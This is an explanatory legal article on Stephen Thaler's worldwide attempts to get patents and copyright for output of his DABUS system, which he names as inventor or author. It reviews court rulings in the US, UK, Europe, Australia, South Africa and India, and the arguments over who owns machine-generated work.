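# Can AI own what it creates? Stephen Thaler's patent and copyright cases worldwide

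## What Thaler asked for and where the cases stand

Stephen Thaler is an American computer scientist who runs the company Imagination Engines. Since 2018 he has applied for patents in 18 jurisdictions, and for copyright registration in the United States and India, on inventions and works that he says his AI systems made without a human creator. He listed the AI system, in most cases one he calls DABUS, as the inventor or author and himself as the owner.

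Thaler has never asked an office to let the machine own anything, though the litigation is often described that way, even by his own company. Imagination Engines' *Machine Generated Art*, a web page about its systems' pictures, presents the legal debate as one over whether AI systems may own the copyright in their art. His lawyers take the opposite position. DABUS "is not a natural or legal person and does not have any rights", according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Patent*, the campaign's status page, last updated on 6 March 2026. (A natural person is a human being. A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties under the law, including a company.) So Thaler needed each office to accept both that a machine was the creator and that the creator's right had somehow passed to him.

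### Inventors, authors and owners

A patent lets its owner stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years. In exchange, the applicant publishes how the invention works. In most countries an examiner checks that it is new, not obvious and useful in industry. Copyright lets its owner control the copying of original works such as pictures and books. It arises as soon as someone makes the work, without an application, though some countries also keep a register.

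Both rights start with the creator. Lord Kitchin set out the British rule for patents in the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). Under the statute, a patent goes "primarily to the inventor", meaning the person who actually devised the invention. Someone else takes priority if a law or an earlier agreement gave them the invention from the moment it was made. Either of them can pass the right on to a successor, but the patent can go "to no other person". Anyone who did not invent the thing must therefore trace their claim, which lawyers call title, back to someone who did. The steps back to the inventor are called the title's derivation.

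If an engineer at a bottling firm devises a new cap as part of her job, she is the inventor and has a right to be named on the patent. Her employer owns the patent, because British law gives employers the inventions their staff make in the course of their duties. The firm only has to tell the patent office who she is and how it acquired her right. That information goes on the public record, where a rival claimant can read it and object. As Abbott (2021) points out, requiring a human name also ensures that people get credit for work they do not own. Copyright law produces much the same result in a different way. The author is the first owner, but the US rule on "work made for hire" treats the employer as the author.

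Companies routinely own inventions they did not make, as Thaler claimed to. His claim was unusual because it did not come through an employee, seller or contract. In Britain, he told the patent office that he had acquired the right to the invention by owning the machine. In the United States, according to *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a ruling by the Federal Circuit, the appeal court for patent cases, he filed a document that purported to assign him all of DABUS's rights as an inventor, and submitted the inventor's sworn statement on its behalf.

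### DABUS and the works in dispute

DABUS stands for Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience (the Federal Circuit has "Science" for the last word). It is software made of artificial neural networks, and Thaler classes it as a "Creativity Machine". Imagination Engines describes the basic method as training a network on examples, holding its input constant, and then disturbing its internal connections. Slight disturbance produces plausible variations on the training material, while too much produces nonsense. In one early demonstration with faces, the useful range lay near a mean "synaptic damage" of 0.06. DABUS joins thousands of such networks, which lets it combine unlike things, and the company says it learned which images appealed to it and made more of them. The Economist's *The inventor who fell in love with his AI* recounts Thaler's belief that DABUS has sensory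 experiences and a stream of consciousness, though none of his applications depends on that belief.

The patent applications cover two inventions. The first is a food or drink container whose wall has a fractal profile, meaning that its shape has similar detail at several scales. Each pit on one side of the wall forms a bulge on the other, so containers can lock together, and the texture is supposed to improve grip and heat transfer. The second is an emergency beacon called the "neural flame". Its light pulses at about four hertz in an uneven pattern with a fractal dimension (a measure of how gappy the sequence is) of about one half. This is meant to make the beacon stand out from competing lights.

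The campaign reports that the British office's preliminary examination found both inventions new, non-obvious and useful. In India, however, the assistant controller held the container design obvious in light of three earlier documents, a ground that would also have defeated the same claims from a human inventor (Indian Patent Office, 2026). The assistant controller also noted that Thaler had offered no experimental data to show that a fractal wall works better than an ordinary interlocking one.

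The copyright cases concern *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture from 2012. The Economist describes it as a hazy view of the opening of a railway tunnel, hung with purple flowers. It belongs to a series that Imagination Engines produced by cutting connections in DABUS at random, to imitate a dying brain. The company says that no human guided the image, but also that a human had installed a network of false "memories" of pain or pleasure to steer what the system reinforced. Thyagarajan's *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* reports that Thaler added in India that he had trained DABUS on his own photographs, selected thesaurus entries and English sentences, but that it made the picture without a text prompt or any human intervention at the time.

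Sources differ on which machine made the 2012 image. The US application listed the "Creativity Machine" as sole author, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and the appeal ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), uses that name. Schneider (2026), a lawyer writing about the same case, credits DABUS, as did Thaler's Indian application. These are probably two names for one system. Thaler told the US patent office that DABUS was a type of Creativity Machine, and his company calls it an "advanced form" of one and credits it with the image. The law firm Miller Nash also reads "Creativity Machine" in the US court papers as a name for DABUS. All of this evidence, however, traces back to Thaler's own statements.

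### The campaign and its reasons

Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey who also practises in the United States, leads the litigation with his group, the Artificial Inventor Project. The project's *Team* page lists attorneys in more than a dozen countries, all working without pay. They bring the applications as test cases.

They filed first in Britain, in October and November 2018, because the office there would examine the substance before asking about inventors. On the forms, they stated that Thaler was not the inventor and named nobody else. In July 2019, within the sixteen months the rules allow, he named DABUS as the inventor. The team then combined both inventions in one application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets a single filing serve as the basis for many national ones.

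The Artificial Inventor Project claims to have been the first to volunteer, when applying for a patent, that a machine had made the invention. It does not claim to have been the first to seek a patent on such an invention. One reason it gives for disclosing the machine's role is that a false statement about inventorship can be a crime in the United States and Canada. It also considers taking credit for a machine's work unfair to people who really do invent things, though not to the machine, and argues that naming the true inventor keeps it clear who owns the patent. Its underlying argument is that if owners can patent what their machines invent, they will build more such machines and publish results that they would otherwise keep secret.

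Candour is a good reason to disclose what DABUS did but a weaker one for naming no human inventor, since Thaler later named himself in Germany and still disclosed the machine's part. The wish for a test case explains the rest of that choice. Abbott said in 2021 that the aim was to challenge established norms of inventorship, which required an application that named no human inventor.

### Nobody tested the claim of autonomy

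The best-known rulings assume that Thaler's account of what DABUS did is true. Lord Kitchin wrote for the UK Supreme Court that the British patent office "did not and could not go behind" Thaler's factual assertions, and that the question whether DABUS really generated the inventions "has therefore never been investigated". The Federal Circuit noted in a footnote that inventorship involves questions of fact, but that the US patent office had not challenged Thaler's version, so the judges had to reason from the undisputed record. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the refusal in the copyright case also relied on Thaler's own statement that no human had contributed creatively.

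Accepting Thaler's account of the facts saved the expense of testing it, since even a true account would not help him if a machine cannot be an inventor. But it means that these judgments are not evidence that an AI system invented a container in 2018. It also limits what they decide. In the British case, Thaler never argued that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool, and Lord Kitchin remarked that the outcome "might well have been different" if he had.

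India's copyright registrar looked more closely at how the picture was made. He considered who had designed the system, chosen its training and supplied its inputs, and concluded that Thaler had caused the picture to exist. But he seems to have relied on Thaler's own description of the process.

### The cases as of December 2026

South Africa is the only country known to have issued a patent with DABUS as the inventor, and its patent office does not examine the substance of applications. The campaign's list of 18 jurisdictions, which counts the European Patent Office as one, also puts Germany and Switzerland under "granted", and SpicyIP's *The Inventor is still Human* (2026) likewise reports patents there, but the project's own summary does not support this. Germany's highest civil court sent the application back to the patent office for more examination, and a Swiss court overturned a refusal.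 Germany did grant a utility model in 2022, a shorter-lived right that the office registers without checking whether the invention is new.

The list also gave India's status as "pending initial examination" in March 2026, although the Indian office had sent its first examination report in October 2021. The office refused the application on 15 April 2026, nearly six weeks after the list was last updated. For the entries marked "March 2026" below, the current status comes from the project's list.

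| Jurisdiction | Named as creator | Outcome | Date | Appeal pending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patents** | | | | |
| South Africa | DABUS | Grant | 2021 | No |
| United States | DABUS | Refusal | Aug 2022; Supreme Court declined review Apr 2023 | No |
| Australia | DABUS | Refusal, after a win at first instance | 2022 | No |
| United Kingdom | DABUS | Refusal | Dec 2023 | No |
| United Kingdom, later applications | Thaler | Refusal | 2025 | No |
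| European Patent Office | DABUS | Refusal | Dec 2021 | No |
| European Patent Office, later application | Thaler | Refusal | Feb 2026 | No |
| Germany | Thaler, using DABUS | Back to the office for examination | 2024 | No |
| Switzerland | Thaler, using DABUS | Court overturned refusal | 2025 | No |
| Japan | DABUS | Refusal | Jan 2025 | No |
| Israel | DABUS | Refusal | By March 2026 | No |
| Taiwan | DABUS | Refusal | By March 2026 | No |
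| Saudi Arabia | DABUS | Refusal, after initial acceptance | By March 2026 | No |
| South Korea | DABUS | Refusal | May 2024 | Yes (March 2026) |
| New Zealand | DABUS | Refusal | 2023 | Yes (March 2026) |
| China | DABUS | Refusal | By March 2026 | Yes (March 2026) |
| Canada | DABUS | Refusal | By March 2026 | Yes (March 2026) |
| Brazil | DABUS | Refusal | By March 2026 | Yes (March 2026) |
| Singapore | DABUS | No decision yet | March 2026 | No |
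| India | DABUS | Refusal | Apr 2026 | Yes |
| **Copyright** | | | | |
| United States | Creativity Machine | Refusal | Mar 2025; Supreme Court declined review Mar 2026 | No |
| India | DABUS | Refusal | Aug 2026 | Yes |

The US Supreme Court has twice declined to hear Thaler's appeals, on 24 April 2023 in the patent case and on 2 March 2026 in the copyright case. According to SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* page, the second petition asked whether copyright can cover AI output made "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". The court denied it without comment, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. Such a denial does not endorse the lower court's ruling. As Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) explains, it leaves that ruling in place and the question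 unaddressed by the Supreme Court. Schneider calls the March denial the end of the road, at least for now, for Thaler's attempt to win protection for AI-generated works, though this applies only to the United States.

In India, Thaler's patent and copyright cases are both now before the Delhi High Court. Patel (2026) reports in *Delhi High Court to test India's approach to AI-assisted patents* that the patent appeal had reached the court by the end of July 2026 and that the judges have asked the patent office to respond. The copyright application dates from March 2022, and the registrar rejected it in August 2026 after Thaler would not agree to change the author's name without conditions. Thyagarajan reports in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author* that on 26 November the court called for a response to his appeal and listed the next hearing for March 2027.

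## Whether a machine can be an inventor or an author

The courts that ruled against Thaler decided what "inventor" and "author" mean in particular statutes, not whether software can be inventive or creative. In American patent law, the definition of "inventor" was almost enough to settle the matter. British, European and Australian judges had no definition that mentioned human beings, so they relied on the inventor's role in the rest of the law.

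### The "individual" in American patent law

The Federal Circuit said it did not need to ponder "metaphysical matters" such as the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems. Since 2011, Congress has defined an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter, or the individuals who did so jointly. Congress did not define "individual", so the judges turned to a 2012 Supreme Court decision on a different statute. That decision held that "individual" ordinarily means a human being unless something indicates that Congress intended another meaning. A general federal law on definitions supports this reading. It extends "person" and "whoever" to companies, partnerships and the like "as well as individuals", and this wording implies that individuals are distinct from those entities.

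The judges also found evidence in the Patent Act against a wider meaning of "individual". Congress referred to the individual as "himself" or "herself", never "itself". The Act also requires inventors to swear that they believe they are the original inventors. The court did not decide whether an AI system can hold beliefs, but it saw no evidence that one can, and noted that Thaler had made the statement on DABUS's behalf.

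Thaler pointed to section 101, under which "whoever" invents something new and useful may obtain a patent. But that section makes patents subject to the Act's other requirements, including the definition of an inventor. "Whoever" covers companies in the section on infringement, but being able to infringe a patent does not show that a company can invent anything.

Thaler made a cleverer argument from section 103, on obviousness, which says that patentability does not depend on "the manner in which the invention was made". He argued that refusing a patent because a machine did the inventing makes the manner matter. Read alone, the words support him, but Congress added them to make clear that an invention can come from routine testing and does not require a "flash of creative genius". The sentence concerns how someone reached an invention, and the court held that it could not override a provision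 on who may be an inventor.

The weakest support for the ruling is two earlier decisions in which the Federal Circuit wrote that only natural persons can be inventors. Those cases were about companies and states, and nobody had raised machines. The court replied that its earlier reasoning had not depended on companies and states being collective bodies. It hardly needed those precedents, given the statutory definition of an inventor.

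### Deviser, person and legal capacity

In the UK Supreme Court, Lord Kitchin had less explicit statutory wording to rely on. Section 7(3) of the Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as "the actual deviser of the invention", without specifying a person, so he relied on the surrounding provisions. Everyone section 7 lists as eligible to receive a patent is a person in law, and section 13 requires the applicant to identify "the person or persons" believed to be the inventor. The exception for leaked inventions also presupposes an inventor who can confide in others and hold beliefs about what those others are entitled to know.

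Most of this shows that an inventor must be a person, which would allow a company to be one. Lord Kitchin relied on a 2007 House of Lords decision for the narrower conclusion that the person must be human. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had described the inventor as the natural person who came up with the inventive concept. Every judge who heard the British case agreed that DABUS meets neither requirement, including Lord Justice Birss in the Court of Appeal, who would have let the applications proceed for another reason.

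The European Patent Convention (EPC), the treaty under which the European Patent Office works, does not define an inventor either. The office's *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021) records Thaler's argument that the drafters had humans in mind but never made a human inventor a condition of getting a patent. The office's Legal Board of Appeal disagreed, in reasons that Just Patent Law's *J 8/20* (2022) reproduces. The Board held that the definition of an inventor as a person with legal capacity was "not merely an assumption on which the EPC was drafted" but the ordinary meaning of the word, for which it cited two dictionaries. The Convention also gives the inventor the right to the patent, and only a person can hold a right.

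India's patent office used a similar test when it refused Thaler's application. It held that an inventor must be a natural or legally recognised person who can hold and transfer rights, according to the IP Helpdesk's *India’s Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision* (2026). Owning the system, its source code or its hardware does not make anyone an inventor, and recognising an AI system as one would take legislation. The office also found the container obvious, so Thaler must overturn both findings to get a patent on it.

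The difference in wording could matter if a legislature gave an AI system legal personality, as legislatures have done for companies. The system might then meet a test of legal capacity, but it would still fail the American and British tests, which require a human being.

### Authors in American copyright law

The Copyright Act of 1976 does not define "author". The D.C. Circuit therefore looked at what the Act's other provisions imply about authors, beginning with their capacity to own property. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. When an author dies, the right to take back a copyright the author signed away passes to a widow, widower, children or grandchildren. The judges observed that if "machine" replaced "author", the Act would refer to a machine's widow. A transfer of copyright needs the owner's signature. Other provisions refer to an author's nationality and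 domicile, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. The Act mentions machines only as tools, with owners who maintain and repair them.

The court stated that none of these provisions sets a necessary condition for authorship. An author may have no widow, children, domicile or conventional signature, and married women in the nineteenth century were authors even though they could not own their copyrights. The court's argument is cumulative, relying on the fact that machines have none of the attributes Congress assumed, while human beings as a class have all of them.

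That argument is persuasive but not conclusive. A rule about widows does not apply when the author leaves no widow, whether the author was an unmarried person or a machine. The length of copyright is not an insurmountable problem either, since Congress already set fixed terms of 95 or 120 years for works that belong to employers.

The history gives the court's reading stronger support. The Copyright Office raised the question of computer authorship in 1966, and from 1973 its rules required a work to owe its origin "to a human agent". In 1974 Congress set up a commission to study new technology and copyright, which concluded that a computer was an "inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter. The judges inferred that "author" already had a settled human meaning when Congress used the word again in 1976. The commission's conclusion is weaker evidence for this because it did not report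 until 1978. For the earlier period the court relied on summaries of the commission's meetings, in which no member had suggested that a computer could be an author.

Thaler also noted that companies can be authors of works made for hire, but the court replied that under the Copyright Act they are only "considered" authors of works that humans created.

The Copyright Office had argued that the Constitution requires a human author, because it empowers Congress to protect the writings of "Authors". The court declined to rule on this argument because the statute was enough to decide the case, and judges avoid constitutional questions they do not need to answer. Congress could therefore still amend the Act to recognize machines as authors, but whether the Constitution would allow it remains undecided.

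### Two judgments in Australia

Australia's Patents Act also leaves "inventor" undefined, and one judge there accepted that a machine could be one. In *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021), Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia began by noting that "inventor" is an agent noun, a word for whatever performs an action, like "dishwasher" or "lawnmower". He observed that "computer" once meant a person who did calculations and now means a machine. The patent office had cited dictionaries that define an inventor as someone who invents. Justice Beach answered that dictionaries record past usage, and that nobody needed a definition covering *something* that invents until such things existed.

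The judge found nothing in the Act that prevented a machine from being an inventor. The Act's stated object is to promote economic wellbeing through technological innovation. Courts had already widened "manner of manufacture", the old phrase for what can be patented, to cover new technologies, and he thought it made little sense to be flexible about inventions but not inventors. The test for obviousness depends on what a hypothetical skilled person would have found obvious, so the real inventor's thought processes do not matter. He agreed that only a person can apply for a patent or own one, but called it a fallacy to conclude that only a person can invent.

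The main obstacle was section 15, which lists who may receive a patent. The list includes "a person who is the inventor", anyone entitled to have the patent assigned to them, and anyone who "derives title to the invention from the inventor". Justice Beach treated these as separate routes. He held that deriving something can simply mean obtaining it from a source, so Thaler could derive title from a machine that had never held it. Other sections that plainly assume a human inventor would not apply to a machine.

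In *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022), five judges of the Federal Court of Australia reversed Justice Beach. They read section 15 as requiring every entitlement to a patent to start with a human inventor. Anyone who derives title from an inventor must derive it from the inventor named first in the section's list, and a thing with no legal identity cannot assign anything. The Patents Acts of 1903 and 1952 had also required everyone else to claim through an "actual inventor", and the judges found nothing to suggest that Parliament meant to change this in the current Act. They traced the law back to the Statute of Monopolies of 1624 and the idea that a patent rewards human ingenuity. They thought Justice Beach had decided what policy was desirable and then attributed it to the legislation.

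The appeal judges conceded that no court had faced the question before, and that older references to an inventor as a "person" did not settle it. Their reading still fits the text better. Justice Beach was right that English grammar allows a machine to be called an inventor, but section 15 also uses the word to mark where ownership begins. His interpretation requires "derives title from" to cover taking something from a source that never had title, which strains the phrase. The High Court of Australia refused Thaler leave to appeal on 11 November 2022, according to vLex's entry for the case.

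### What the South African grant proves

South Africa granted its patent on 28 July 2021, two days before Justice Beach's judgment, according to Adams & Adams' *South African Patent Office’s Recent Grant of a Patent for an Invention* (2021). Morrison Foerster's *AI as a Patent Inventor* says that the patent office checks only the paperwork, and that the application was helped by the lack of a definition of "inventor" in South African patent law. It adds that third parties can still challenge the patent in court. The office had not explained the grant when The Conversation covered it.

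South African commentators disagreed about the merits of their country's patent grant. In *DABUS*, Naidoo called the grant groundbreaking. Writing in TechCentral, he acknowledged that some intellectual property experts had called it a mistake or an oversight, but argued that government policy supported it. *AI inventorship* (Thaldar and Naidoo, 2021) contrasted the grant with the European and American refusals, which its abstract described as strictly textual.

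Another article in TechCentral argued that the patent is deficient and that the office should have rejected it. Under the South African Act, an application must come from the inventor or from "any person acquiring from him" the right to apply. The article also rejected the argument that the office had to accept DABUS because nobody had objected at the international stage.

The critics have the better legal argument, since the South African wording sets up the same chain of ownership on which Thaler lost in Britain and Australia. Government policy might be a good reason for Parliament to admit machine inventors, but nothing suggests that the patent office considered it. *DABUS gains territory in South Africa and Australia* (Oriakhogba, 2021) reviews the grant together with Justice Beach's ruling, but only the ruling gives reasons that another court could adopt or reject. The Federal Circuit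 gave the grant no weight because the South African office was not interpreting American law.

### Whether the statutes are merely out of date

The main objection to the refusals is that legislators described inventors and authors as human because they knew of no others. On this view, the statutes' personal pronouns and references to widows reflect the technology of the time, and courts are mistaking them for a decision to exclude machines.

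This is largely right as history, and some of the judges who ruled against Thaler said so. Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing, whom Lord Kitchin quoted with approval, thought it clear that Parliament did not have thinking machines in mind in 1977. The objection is weaker in the United States. Congress chose the word "individual" as recently as 2011, and it had a commission studying computers when it passed the Copyright Act. But that commission called computers inert because they did only what people directed them to do, which was reasonable in 1978 but does not describe modern AI systems well.

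Old words often cover new things, and the meaning of "inventor" has widened before, but it does not follow that courts should now extend it to machines. The Australian appeal judges recounted that English law once counted a person who brought an invention home from abroad as its "true and first inventor", at a time when foreign travel was dangerous. That importer could hold a patent even though he had devised nothing. Because a machine cannot hold one, a court that called it an inventor would still have to decide who gets the patent. The judges listed the machine's owner, the software's developer, the owner of the copyright in the code and the person who supplied the data as candidates. They also asked whether obviousness should still depend on what a skilled human would find obvious.

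Choosing among those answers means designing a new rule, so Elisabeth Laing concluded that Parliament would have to amend the Act. The D.C. Circuit took the same view of copyright. It noted that Congress had extended copyright protection to photographs, sound recordings and computer programs, and said Congress could deal with machines like *Star Trek*'s Data if they ever arrived.

### Candour and credit

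The campaign's argument that naming a human would be false and unfair does not depend on the age of the statutes. Justice Beach quoted an example from a 2016 article by Abbott, in which someone asks an AI system for a phone battery that lasts twice as long, gives it some published schematics, and gets back a finished design. Abbott thinks it unfair to reward that person for recognising what the system produced. If recognition were enough, an intern or a house guest who happened to see the output first might be the inventor. Naming the system's creator does not solve the problem, he argued in The Global Legal Post's *South Africa issues world's first patent listing AI as inventor*, because someone who made no substantial contribution would be breaking patent law if named as the inventor.

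The European Board of Appeal was unconvinced. It found no public right under the Convention to know who made an invention, since inventors can keep their names off the published patent. On fairness, it said an applicant can explain the machine's role in the technical description. The applicant still has to complete the form that asks for the inventor, but the Board accepted Thaler's fallback argument that the duty to name one does not apply when no human made the invention. An honest applicant could therefore leave the name out. Thaler is not usually credited with winning this point. His fallback request still failed because he had to show where his right to the patent came from, and owning the machine did not make him an inventor's successor.

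In Britain, one judge, Lord Justice Birss, would have allowed the applications because Thaler had honestly stated who he believed the inventor was, and in his view the patent office could require nothing more. The Supreme Court answered that the law makes allowance for an applicant's belief so that nobody loses a patent through a genuine mistake. Thaler had made no mistake about the facts but had named a machine, which could not be an inventor in law.

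The Australian appeal judges questioned the premise that there was no human to name. The parties had agreed that Thaler was not the inventor, but who counts as an inventor is a question of law, and nobody had explored whether the application had a human inventor. The same doubt applies to Abbott's battery example, where he assumes that the person who set the goal and chose the material contributed too little to be an inventor. A court would have to decide that. Even Justice Beach thought that DABUS, as Thaler had described it, was only semi-autonomous.

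## Who owns output with no human creator: the machine, its owner or nobody

If Thaler is right that no human created the container, the beacon or the picture, the rights might belong to the machine, its owner or nobody. If they belong to nobody, everyone would be free to copy the output once it is public. Thaler claims the rights as the machine's owner.

### The machine

No court or office in these cases has treated DABUS as a person, so it cannot own anything. The D.C. Circuit seems to give two answers to the harder question of whether something that cannot own property can still be an author. The US Copyright Act gives copyright to the author as soon as the work exists, and the judges concluded that "an entity that cannot own property cannot be an author under the statute". Yet they also mentioned nineteenth-century married women who were authors but could not own their copyrights, because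 coverture put a wife's property under her husband's control.

The first statement is about the present Act and the second is about older law, but that difference does not fully reconcile them. The court treated no single provision as a necessary condition for authorship, so its first statement is too strong as written. The ability to own property is better read as one of several signs that Congress meant authors to be human.

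The example of coverture helps Thaler a little, because it shows that one person can be the author while another owns the copyright. But coverture was an established rule about what happened to a wife's rights, and Thaler needed a comparable rule for machines.

In India, Thaler first tried to show that DABUS could be a legal person. Indian law treats companies, and for limited purposes Hindu idols, as legal persons. The idols act in court through a human manager called a shebait. The Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026) records that Thaler later dropped this claim and accepted that DABUS could not own property or sue. He still argued that if a film company can be an author, "person" must be wide enough to include DABUS.

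The registrar replied that film companies are already persons through incorporation, and that the Copyright Act merely names the producer as a film's author. He rejected the comparison with idols for a similar reason: "legal personality precedes representation; it is not derived from representation". A shebait can speak for an idol because Indian law already recognises the idol as a person, but Thaler's willingness to speak for DABUS does not make it a person.

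That answers Thaler's argument, but the idol is still hard to explain for anyone who thinks a legal person must have a mind. DABUS lacks legal recognition, which a legislature could give it. Borthakur makes a related criticism in *The Thaler Decision in India*, arguing that the country's patent ruling defended the existing law only by reaffirming its assumptions about creativity, agency and legal personality.

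Some American states are moving to rule out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law against it in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Idaho and Utah laws stop government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*. Oklahoma's House passed a bill against AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. In April, Tennessee's legislature passed a bill that excludes AI from the definition of "natural person". It was awaiting the governor's signature on 26 April, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), and The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in late June.

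The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further by declaring AI systems "nonsentient" as well as denying them personhood. It would also bar them from being spouses, managers or property owners, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump’s Opposition to State-Level Laws*. The bill was still in a House committee in April 2026. Its sponsor's main concern is liability. He wants to stop people from blaming an AI system for what they did with it, according to Evans (2025) in *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood*.

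The Regulatory Review's article argues that state laws barring machines from owning property are premature and close the question permanently. The second objection is overstated, since a later legislature can repeal a statute. These laws also don't determine who owns what a machine produces. They matter little to Thaler, because federal law governs patents and copyrights and he agrees that DABUS can't own anything.

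### From employee to employer

Suppose the bottling-firm engineer who devised a new cap had invented the fractal container instead. Section 39 of the British Patents Act gives the invention to her employer if she made it in the course of her normal duties and those duties could reasonably be expected to lead to an invention. As Lord Justice Birss explained in the Court of Appeal's *Thaler v Comptroller* (2021), the firm owns the right from the moment she makes the invention, so she doesn't have to transfer it. The firm applies for the patent, names her as the inventor, and states that it claims the right as her employer. It gets the patent if the container is new and not obvious.

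With DABUS in the engineer's place, the first step fails because a machine cannot be an inventor. The second fails because section 39 applies to employees, and Thaler accepted that DABUS was not one. A firm can also acquire an invention through an agreement with the inventor or a later transfer, but both require an inventor who can make contracts and hold rights. Anyone may file an application, so Thaler could still do that. But the patent office also asked who the inventor was and how Thaler had acquired the right, and he had no valid answer to either question.

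Thaler first claimed that DABUS had transferred its rights to him. In July 2019 he described himself to the British patent office as DABUS's "assignee", the person to whom an owner signs over a right. He had dropped that claim by the time he reached the Court of Appeal, because DABUS could not enter into a transaction with him. His American assignment has the same flaw, since DABUS had no rights to sign over and no capacity to sign.

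In India, Thaler argued that he needed no assignment because he had built and trained the system and nobody else claimed the picture. He cited a rule that can make the person who commissions certain works their first owner. The registrar found that neither this nor any other exception applied. The registrar also said the lack of a rival claimant did not help Thaler, because people who want a licence also use the copyright register and need to see how the listed owner acquired the right from the listed author.

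### Work made for hire and the word "considered"

In the United States, Thaler argued that he was DABUS's employer. Under the rule on works made for hire, the employer "is considered the author" and owns the copyright. The Copyright Office's review board replied that he and the machine had no contract. The district court held that the rule applies only if a copyright exists for the employer to claim, and that the picture in this case never had one.

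The D.C. Circuit focused on the word "considered". The law treats the employer as the author of something another person created, so that the rights pass to the employer instantly, but Congress did not write that the employer is the author.

The word "considered" shows that the employer is a stand-in, which answers Thaler's point that companies can be authors, but it does not show that the actual creator must be human. For that, the court relied on another part of the Act, which protects only "original works of authorship", including works made for hire. Because it had held that authorship means human authorship, the court concluded that nobody can own a machine's picture as a work made for hire.

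### First possession

Thaler also told the UK Supreme Court that he owned the inventions because he was the first person to possess them, which is how someone comes to own a wild animal or an abandoned object. But before anyone applies for a patent, an invention is information. Lord Justice Arnold, who wrote the main majority opinion in the Court of Appeal, cited a long line of cases holding that nobody can own information, even when it is secret.

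He illustrated this with an Australian case about a nectarine. A grower had bred a successful variety, and a trespasser stole four twigs from his orchard and grafted them to grow his own trees. The court ordered the trespasser to hand over the wood because he had taken a trade secret, not because the grower owned the genetic information. Thaler could likewise sue someone who stole DABUS's unpublished designs, but that would not entitle him to a patent.

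Abbott argued against treating whoever recognises an invention as its inventor, since a house guest might see the machine's output first. By the same reasoning, the guest would defeat Thaler's claim to first possession unless owning the machine gave Thaler a better right. Thaler's case therefore depends on accession, the rule that the owner of a thing also owns what it produces.

### Accession, from calves to bitcoin

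The rule comes from Roman law. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, gave the growth of vegetables and the pregnancy of animals as examples. He also described an exception, which Thaler's side had less reason to stress. Someone who makes wine from another person's grapes owns the wine and only has to pay for the grapes. If that applied to inventions, a person who ran someone else's AI system might have a better claim than its owner. Thaler both owned and ran his system, so the courts did not have to choose.

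The UK Supreme Court rejected Thaler's accession argument for two reasons. First, the Act lets other people claim only through an inventor, and on Thaler's account of the facts there was none. Second, accession concerns new *tangible* property produced by existing tangible property, while DABUS had produced concepts and descriptions. Lord Kitchin saw "no principled basis" for extending the rule to these.

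The Artificial Inventor Project gives five examples of accession: fruit from a tree, calves from a cow, physical paintings from a 3D printer, bitcoin from a mining system and the goodwill of a business. These examples are useful for testing the court's second reason.

Fruit, calves and the printed painting all fit it exactly, but the painting supports the court's reasoning more than Thaler's. Owning the printer may make someone the owner of the printed object, but not of the copyright in the picture, and Thaler was seeking that kind of right.

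Bitcoin is harder to explain, because it is intangible and miners own what they mine. But they do not clearly own it by accession. The bitcoin software credits new coins to whatever address the miner chooses, so a person who rents the computers can receive the coins instead of the computers' owner. The project's best example is goodwill, a business's power to attract customers, which is intangible and belongs to whoever owns the business. Goodwill shows that intangible property can come with ownership of something else, so the distinction between tangible and intangible property cannot be the whole explanation.

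Arnold had a better argument, that owning the machine does not bring exclusive control of the idea because one person's use of an invention does not stop anyone else from using it. By contrast, a calf can be in only one field at a time, and only the holder of the right digital key can spend a bitcoin. Goodwill is less clear-cut, but a rival cannot usually take over a firm's reputation without harming the firm.

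The right to apply for a patent exists only because the Patents Act grants it to inventors and those who claim through them. Thaler could answer that he wanted this right, which is exclusive, but without an inventor there was no such right for the machine's owner to acquire. The court's second reason therefore depends heavily on its first.

The patent office's lawyer gave a less convincing counterexample, which Arnold accepted. If one person takes a photograph with another's camera, the photographer owns the copyright. But the camera's owner is competing with a human author, and Thaler was not. Arnold also mentioned in passing, more revealingly, that under a British Act of 1956 the owner of the film owned the copyright in a photograph. Parliament can evidently give an intangible right to the owner of the equipment or materials, but it did so by statute. Abbott, arguing for Thaler, admitted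 that he knew of no case in which a court had extended accession in this way.

### Lord Justice Birss's dissent

Birss thought the patent office had no power to ask the question the other judges were answering. He considered Thaler's honest statement about the inventor sufficient, since "it does not follow that all inventions have a person who invented them" and the office could leave the inventor's name blank.

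Birss based his argument about ownership on the history of the Patents Act of 1977. Under the previous law, an applicant who was not the inventor had to file the inventor's written consent. A government committee reported in 1970 that the patent office could not check such papers, and that people could lose their patents because of honest mistakes in them. Birss read the Act as Parliament's response. It presumes that the applicant is entitled to the patent, and a person who claims a better right can challenge this in separate proceedings. An applicant may write "by assignment" without producing the document. Thaler had written that he owned the machine. That was a complete explanation if the law gave a machine's owner the right to its inventions, and Birss saw no need to decide whether it did.

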